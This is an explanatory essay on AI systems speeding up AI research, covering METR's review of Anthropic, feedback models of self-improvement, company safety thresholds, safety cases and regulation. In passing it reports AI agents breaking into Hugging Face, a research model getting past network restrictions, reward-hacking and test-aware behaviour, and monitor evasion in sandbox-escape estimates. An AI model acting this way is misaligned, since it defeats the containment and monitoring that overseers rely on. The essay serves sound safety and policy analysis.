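In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

Work done "under human direction" can involve a lot of help. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents that need help can still be useful, but the number of tasks they complete then also reflects the work of the people who helped them. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making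 strong progress" towards it.

### Papers that their original authors rejected

Well-defined tasks leave out much of research, including the choice of what to try. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this broader work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which Salvaggio cited against fully autonomous RSI. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the problem was not limited to Claude.

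Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach. But the experiment has an advantage over the laboratories' measurements because people outside the loop set the standard.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence about a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models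 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
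| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores the misleading ones.

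The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. Three unreleased models from the following months make that explanation hard to defend, but a jump combined with faster growth is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. The distinction matters because a single larger model could cause a jump, while a lasting change in the rate needs a continuing cause.

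METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data, more staff or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not account for how long it lasted. METR thinks such factors probably did play a large part in late 2025.

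Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had criticised similar evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the wording of the survey and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The polls suggest that AI helps a great deal, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a twelvefold gain from a fourfold one.

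METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. AI mostly helped by assisting researchers, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

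### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is also missing. Outsiders can examine the AECI scores, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration.

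Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

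The secrecy has a reasonable purpose, but METR's independence only partly makes up for it. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

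METR said its estimate could be too high, because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and because AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. It said the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and because AECI has sometimes underestimated growth in what models do outside benchmarks.

### Anthropic's lower figure

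Anthropic's own public account was more cautious. Its August 2026 risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because models were reaching top scores on its most concrete tests. In September Anthropic again found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

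The two accounts are closer than they look, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to research without it. METR's headline figure compares the current rate of progress with the rate before October 2025, whatever caused the change. METR's guesses allow a rough conversion. If the rate has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without that contribution would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Replacing the 2 with METR's 1.3 and 3 gives about 1.2 and 2.1. These results are somewhat too low because they leave out the help AI was already giving before October 2025, but most of the range is consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2".

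The dates also differ. The August report covered models that existed in July, while METR's estimate is for October, after Anthropic had trained at least two more models.

The disagreement was clearer over how Anthropic had presented its evidence. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk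 of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's criticism seems fair. An estimate of 1.97 with an error of several tenths cannot show whether the true value is above or below 2, so the November reports are weak grounds for announcing that Anthropic passed a precise threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

For overall progress to double in speed, the people doing the research must work more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) derives this in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

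1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. For example, if each used to contribute half, doubling the total means that algorithms go from 0.5 to 1.5, three times their old rate. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must go 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
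2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments get no extra compute, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then rise by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough figure for the present is a factor of 10.

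She notes that this closely matches the factor of 12 that employees reported. The match is weak support, since both numbers are very uncertain. The second step is particularly sensitive to the weight given to labour. If that weight were 70% instead of 50%, labour would need to rise by a factor of only about 2.7 to 4.8.

Cotra and thezvi make a naive extrapolation from METR's results. If each speed-up produces better models that bring a larger speed-up, the process could run away within about a year. A doubled rate of progress doesn't show that this will happen, because the pace could level off once the easier improvements run out, even if AI caused the whole increase.

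### When the loop feeds itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the difference between fast progress and progress that amplifies itself. The model borrows an idea from epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Here the question is whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Four quantities matter:

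- **Gain**, *a*, is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **Closure**, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches a successor.
- **Hardness**, σ, is how quickly further improvements become more difficult as AI advances.
- **Delay**, τ, is the time between an improvement and its return as faster research.

The first three give a reproduction number:

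R = χa/σ.

If R is above 1, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle. If it is below 1, they fade. The derivation considers a small extra improvement ξ on top of a steady rate of progress v:

dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vgξ(t − τ), where g = χa.

The first term is the loss from harder problems, and the second is the gain from the improvement made one delay earlier. The extra improvement can sustain itself only if g is at least σ. The rate v multiplies both terms, so more money or staff can speed up progress without moving R across 1.

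Closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory can have high closure with many people involved if they assess and adopt good ideas efficiently. Agents that work without people have low closure if nobody can use their results. The rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues would have contributed nothing to a successor. AlphaEvolve's kernel rules went straight into training, but the gain was small.

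This numerical example uses a gain of 3 and Burtsev's capability scale, where 0 is the present and 1 is the limit of current research methods. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises as AI improves. Hardness at capability x is 2/(1 − x).

| Capability | Closure | Hardness | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

At a capability of 0.2, an extra improvement of 0.01 could raise research productivity by 3%. Closure reduces this gain to about 2.6%. The remaining problems are also harder, which lowers productivity by 2.5%. The gain slightly exceeds the loss, so the improvement amplifies itself. This happens only at capabilities from about 0.11 to 0.30, above which the loss from harder problems exceeds the gain.

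However high v is, the delay limits how fast an extra improvement can grow, to at most a factor of R per delay period. With R = 1.06 and Burtsev's half-year delay, that is 6% every six months, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary progress. With R = 2, the improvement could double every six months.

Even this brief, mild amplification greatly shortens the time to advanced AI in the model. Burtsev places human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The model reaches these levels after 24 and 96 years without feedback, and after 12.9 and 24.7 years with a gain of 3. With a gain of 0.5, R never rises above 1, but the model still reaches them 2.7 and 22 years earlier than without feedback. Progress can therefore be rapid with R below 1, and a loop can have R above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

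Nobody has measured the gain, closure or hardness of a real laboratory, so Burtsev chose the baseline to match expert surveys and the other values to illustrate different outcomes. The resulting dates are not forecasts. The hard limit at 1 is also an assumption. A new research method could raise the limit, make improvements easier again and start another period of amplification.

### Ideas that pass between laboratories

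A laboratory's own R may also be too narrow a measure, since improvements spread through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose that an improvement at either of two similar laboratories leads to an average of 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other. Each laboratory's own R is 0.8, so its improvements would fade if it worked alone. Across both laboratories, however, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so the improvements would grow.

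Burtsev's model gives some support to McCandlish's defence of the redactions, because a published account of what sped up Anthropic's research could raise R for the industry even if it did nothing for Anthropic. The model also implies that a study of one company, however thorough, can miss feedback that runs through its competitors.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham use economics to derive a closely related threshold (Cunningham et al., 2026). They use elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The note appeared more than three months before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

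In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the implications of those findings. He divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. As an invented example, suppose AI that is 1% better supplies 2% more labour, each 1% of labour adds 0.5% to total effort, and each 1% of effort makes AI 0.8% better. A 1% improvement then leads to a further improvement of 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%, and the next round adds 0.64%. Each round adds less than the last, and the whole series, including the original 1%, adds up to 5%.

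Davidson thinks METR's evidence makes the first link much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labour. He changed his view of the second link only slightly. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. The third link looks somewhat stronger, since part of the acceleration came from progress being easier than expected. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

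METR measured only one large change in speed, which is a poor basis for extrapolation because R depends on whether the next improvement in models brings a bigger or smaller change. A laboratory could investigate this with something like a swap test. It would give similar research teams either an older or a newer model, with the same compute and the same problems, and compare how far each team got. Repeating the test over several generations of models would show whether each new model added more to research than the last. The drawback is that half the teams would have to work for months without the best model available.

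## Company and government conditions on automated AI development

Managers at an AI laboratory decide whether to start a training run, whether staff may use the resulting model, and whether to release it. Since 2023 the leading companies have published policies that make some of these decisions depend on what a model can do. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all include conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. A few of the conditions concern automated AI research.

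| | Gate on a code change | Company condition |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One frozen candidate | A model, or the plan for a training run |
| Evidence | Results on new tasks, sometimes with a stated chance of error | Tests, written arguments and expert judgement |
| When it applies | Before every rewrite | When a model reaches a threshold, or before and during a run |
| Who can change it | Ideally, only people outside the loop | The company that it restricts |
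| After a mistake | Engineers restore the old version | The company can withdraw the model, but harm to outsiders remains |

A reinforcement-learning run changes a model's weights thousands of times without anyone approving each change. A condition on the run therefore has to cover every version that training might produce. The statistical rules for code rewrites avoid this problem because they apply to one fixed candidate at a time.

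### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, which it treats as one of three areas that could lead to severe harm, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

A model reaches **High** if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls. A High rating in any area also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 seems close to the High threshold, although people had to help with many of its longer tasks.

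A model reaches **Critical** if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough:

- The company has a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- For several months, models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would then take about four weeks.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

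The second sign would appear late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would meet the definition only after making what would have been 15 months of progress at its 2024 pace, or about three model generations. The first sign should appear earlier, but it is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that the framework has no criterion for "superhuman", although AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks.

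An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. The GreaterWrong critique objects that the company is grading itself. According to the documentation for GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, but none tested self-improvement.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

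Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to resemble OpenAI's framework more closely. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, quotes the policy's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

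Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. It dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, so Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The early-warning threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so it mattered whether Anthropic's estimate of the speedup was just above or just below 2.

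The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the *acceleration* level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the *automation* level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Both levels call for stronger protection against theft of the model. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. According to the LessWrong comparison, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

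| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Help to researchers, then full automation or a fivefold pace | A doubled pace of progress | A substantially faster pace, then automation of any research team |
| What must follow | Stronger security, then a halt until adequate safeguards exist | A published assessment of the risk and the safeguards | Stronger security and a review before large-scale internal use |
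| Who judges | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Company leadership, with outside reviewers | Internal councils |
| Who can revise the rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |

The same laboratory could meet some of these thresholds and not others. If AI had doubled its pace of progress, the laboratory would have reached Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but it would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold pace. The companies also measure different things. If a model greatly improved researchers' productivity but a shortage of computing power kept overall progress almost unchanged, the model might count as High at OpenAI without triggering a threshold based on pace.

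None of the three policies requires a swap test. A company could reach a threshold because its models got better at research, because it hired more people, or because some problems turned out to be easy. The cause matters less for safety than for science, since fast progress can outpace oversight whatever causes it. But a company that doesn't know the cause will struggle to predict whether progress will keep accelerating.

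### What the 2026 pauses tested

The first real test of OpenAI's cyber threshold came in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, High, not Critical. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

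In August the company found that another model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Work on Astra continued where it met new security standards.

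This was less than the complete halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model with no specified safeguards, but OpenAI only suspected then that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, along with stronger safeguards for release. The 2025 framework had also stated that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, when Astra was already close to the threshold.

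Later that September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

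The pauses are good evidence that companies can stop valuable work when they decide to. No company attributed a pause to a threshold for automated research, however, so the pauses are weak evidence about those thresholds. OpenAI paused work because of cyber capabilities and containment failures.

### Safety cases before a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, whether or not the model has reached a capability threshold. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI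 called them an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out what the documents should cover:

- **Alignment.** The team reviews its training data and graders for anything that might reward bad behaviour. It uses agents to find and repair faulty training environments in which a model could score well by cheating. It also checks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
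- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the sandbox and the computers that run it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. They store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors must catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run stops automatically.

Someone from a different team then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

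Every written argument is open to bias, because a team that wants to start its run has a reason to overlook problems. Similarly, a loop that controls its own evaluator can drift towards a favourable score. The dissenting report reduces this bias by using a critic from another team, but the critic and all the named reviewers still work for OpenAI.

Safety cases also lack the error limits of the statistical gates. Suppose a sandbox blocks 99% of a model's attempts to escape and a monitor catches 95% of them. If the two fail independently, about one attempt in 2,000 will escape unnoticed (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005), so 10,000 attempts would produce about five unnoticed escapes. If the sandbox and the monitor share a flaw, the number could be as high as 100, because every attempt that beats the sandbox might also evade the monitor. A safety case has to justify the assumption of independence as well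 as the two percentages.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considered the proposal far better than current practice, but doubted that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was its reliance on listing known risks. He also wanted an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. This seems right for a self-improving system, since an attempt that fails today says something about what a more capable successor might try.

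By November OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. During training, the company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned. It considers training without live internet access the responsible approach.

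A good safety case would make a training run less dangerous, but it would not determine how much of the research AI should do. A laboratory could automate every research job and still produce an acceptable safety case for each run, so the thresholds for self-improvement would still be necessary.

### A common yardstick

In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed extending such conditions to the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and would face changing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist,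 Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with *perplexity*, in combination with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives the actual token in position i a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ].

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate it with little compute at any point in training, and it is harder to inflate by accident than a score on a small benchmark.

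According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexities are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, so that −Σ ln pᵢ is 2,000 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their perplexities are e² (about 7.4) and e¹·⁶ (about 5.0), although the second predicts the passage no better. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

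More seriously, perplexity misses self-improvement that happens outside the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its harness while its model stayed the same, so the model's perplexity would not have changed. Pachocki made the related point that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity would therefore also need a test of the complete agent.

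### The Beijing statement

Scientists had proposed a much simpler rule in March 2024, under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This included an AI system building new systems of similar or greater ability. The rule was one of several "red lines" for AI development in a statement signed by Chinese and Western researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing.

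The statement required no measurement of speed or capability, so a developer could not dispute whether a measurement was 1.9 or 2.1. However, it did not define "improvement" or "approval". Taken literally, it prohibits the harmless prompt editor described earlier, which improves its own prompts without review. The supervised reviser might be acceptable, since an engineer approves every change. Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is acceptable depends on whether starting the program counts as approving its 80 rewrites in advance.

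An engineer who approves 500 changes a day without understanding them would also satisfy an approval requirement but provide little protection. By contrast, the company policies specify evidence in some detail but allow a model to do a great deal of research before any threshold applies. A sensible rule would combine the two approaches by requiring human approval for deep changes and stating what the approver must have checked.

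The statement has no legal force, and AI companies have moved towards more automation since 2024. Some researchers are still concerned. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI experts, too few to represent the field. Of these, 23 thought that an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 called such automation a "severe and urgent" risk.

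### Calls to slow down and to let outsiders look

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match the commitment on evaluators. The same month, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere published a paper warning that automated AI research might be imminent. According to thezvi, they called on the government to quickly gain insight into the situation.

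Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to some outside access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", except to certain information such as its model designs. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, assess its safety systems, but METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. OpenAI then signed agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI grades itself, but the agreements don't give the assessors a veto, and the announced topics don't include the self-improvement thresholds.

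Sarma and colleagues at RAND looked for government policies that would perform well across a range of plausible paths for AI progress. Requiring companies to report the automation figures they now leave out would meet this criterion, since the figures would be useful whether progress is fast or slow.

They also identify a danger that capability thresholds can miss. An AI agent that does research inside a company has an insider's access to the company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised the agent could subtly influence future systems, even if the agent was far too weak to automate research by itself. Security conditions should therefore depend on what an agent can access as well as how capable it is.

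### Laws that reach inside the laboratory

Most AI law applies when a company offers a product. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also covers a company's internal use of its own models. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

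The act therefore makes a company's own promises partly enforceable, but it sets no limit on self-improvement, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The act also applies only to promises in the document that the company files under it. OpenAI files a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also addresses the European Union's AI Act. This framework covers models released to the public and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, so they would be harder to apply to a model that a company never released.

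Courts might impose stricter conditions. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that it considered a loss of control, according to ITPro. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until independent parties approved its safeguards. If a court granted such an order, OpenAI would have to meet a condition that it could not change. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also commits its signatories to independent assessments, but it is voluntary.

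### Keeping people in the research

All these conditions assume that companies will keep automating research, and concern only when they should stop to check. Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta, question the goal of automating research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of AI that replaces them. They call this *co-improvement* because the people should also become better researchers.

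They argue that joint research by humans and AI would be faster as well as safer. Major advances in AI have usually combined new data with new methods, and people found those combinations only after many dead ends. Humans and AI are currently good at different parts of this work, so a team of both should find the next advance sooner than either alone. People involved at every step can also notice when the research is heading in a bad direction, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal to the end.

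They propose measuring how well AI systems collaborate with people and training them to do it better, as developers already do with coding. New benchmarks would test how well an AI helps people choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors. The aim would be to improve research rather than to produce more papers. Foerster had co-written *The AI Scientist*, which describes one of the fully automated systems they contrast with their approach.

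The paper presents no experiment comparing the two approaches. Evidence from 2026 supports its claim about speed for now, since agents were poor at choosing hypotheses and METR found that AI helped Anthropic mostly by assisting researchers. The claim will be harder to defend if AI becomes better at every part of research. Human involvement would then slow the work, and a company would need a reason other than speed to keep people involved. Weston and Foerster offer safety as that reason, but competitors may not accept it. Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their approach would still need a rule for that stage.

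Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejects fully autonomous AI research outright. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he argued that research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He pointed to Anthropic's own charts as evidence that research was approaching full autonomy, and called this "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". On this view, a better safety case would not be enough, because the people evaluating it would soon be too slow to keep up.

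In the same article, John Thickstun of Cornell was more measured, noting that attempts to have models train and improve other models had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. If that remains true, reviewers will have more time than Aguirre fears. But Thickstun was describing past attempts, and a condition that took effect only after a creative leap would be of little use if the leap also brought the loss of control.

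### The cost to a careful developer

The main practical objection to these conditions is that they put whoever follows them at a disadvantage. If a careful company pauses and a careless one does not, the careless one may build the most capable system first. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. The company also wrote that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

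The longer a condition lasts, the more of its lead a company loses. A company with a three-month lead would lose about an eighth of it in an 11-day pause. If safeguards slowed all its research by 20% for a year, it would lose about 2.4 months, which is most of the lead. The objection that conditions let competitors catch up is therefore weak against short, rare pauses and much stronger against permanent restrictions. It also depends on competitors continuing at full speed. Ideas spread between laboratories, so a pause at the leading one may slow its followers too.

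Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its standard still depends on how a careless rival behaves. If two companies had the same clause and each misjudged the other's safeguards, both could lower their standards in turn.

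Shared rules would answer the objection more directly, because no company would gain by ignoring them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Competition law complicates such agreements, since companies that jointly delay their products could look like a cartel. Thezvi has suggested that the leading company hold back its next model for a while if its rivals are doing the same, without any formal agreement. This could work among a few companies that watch one another closely, but it would fail once one believed another was training in secret.
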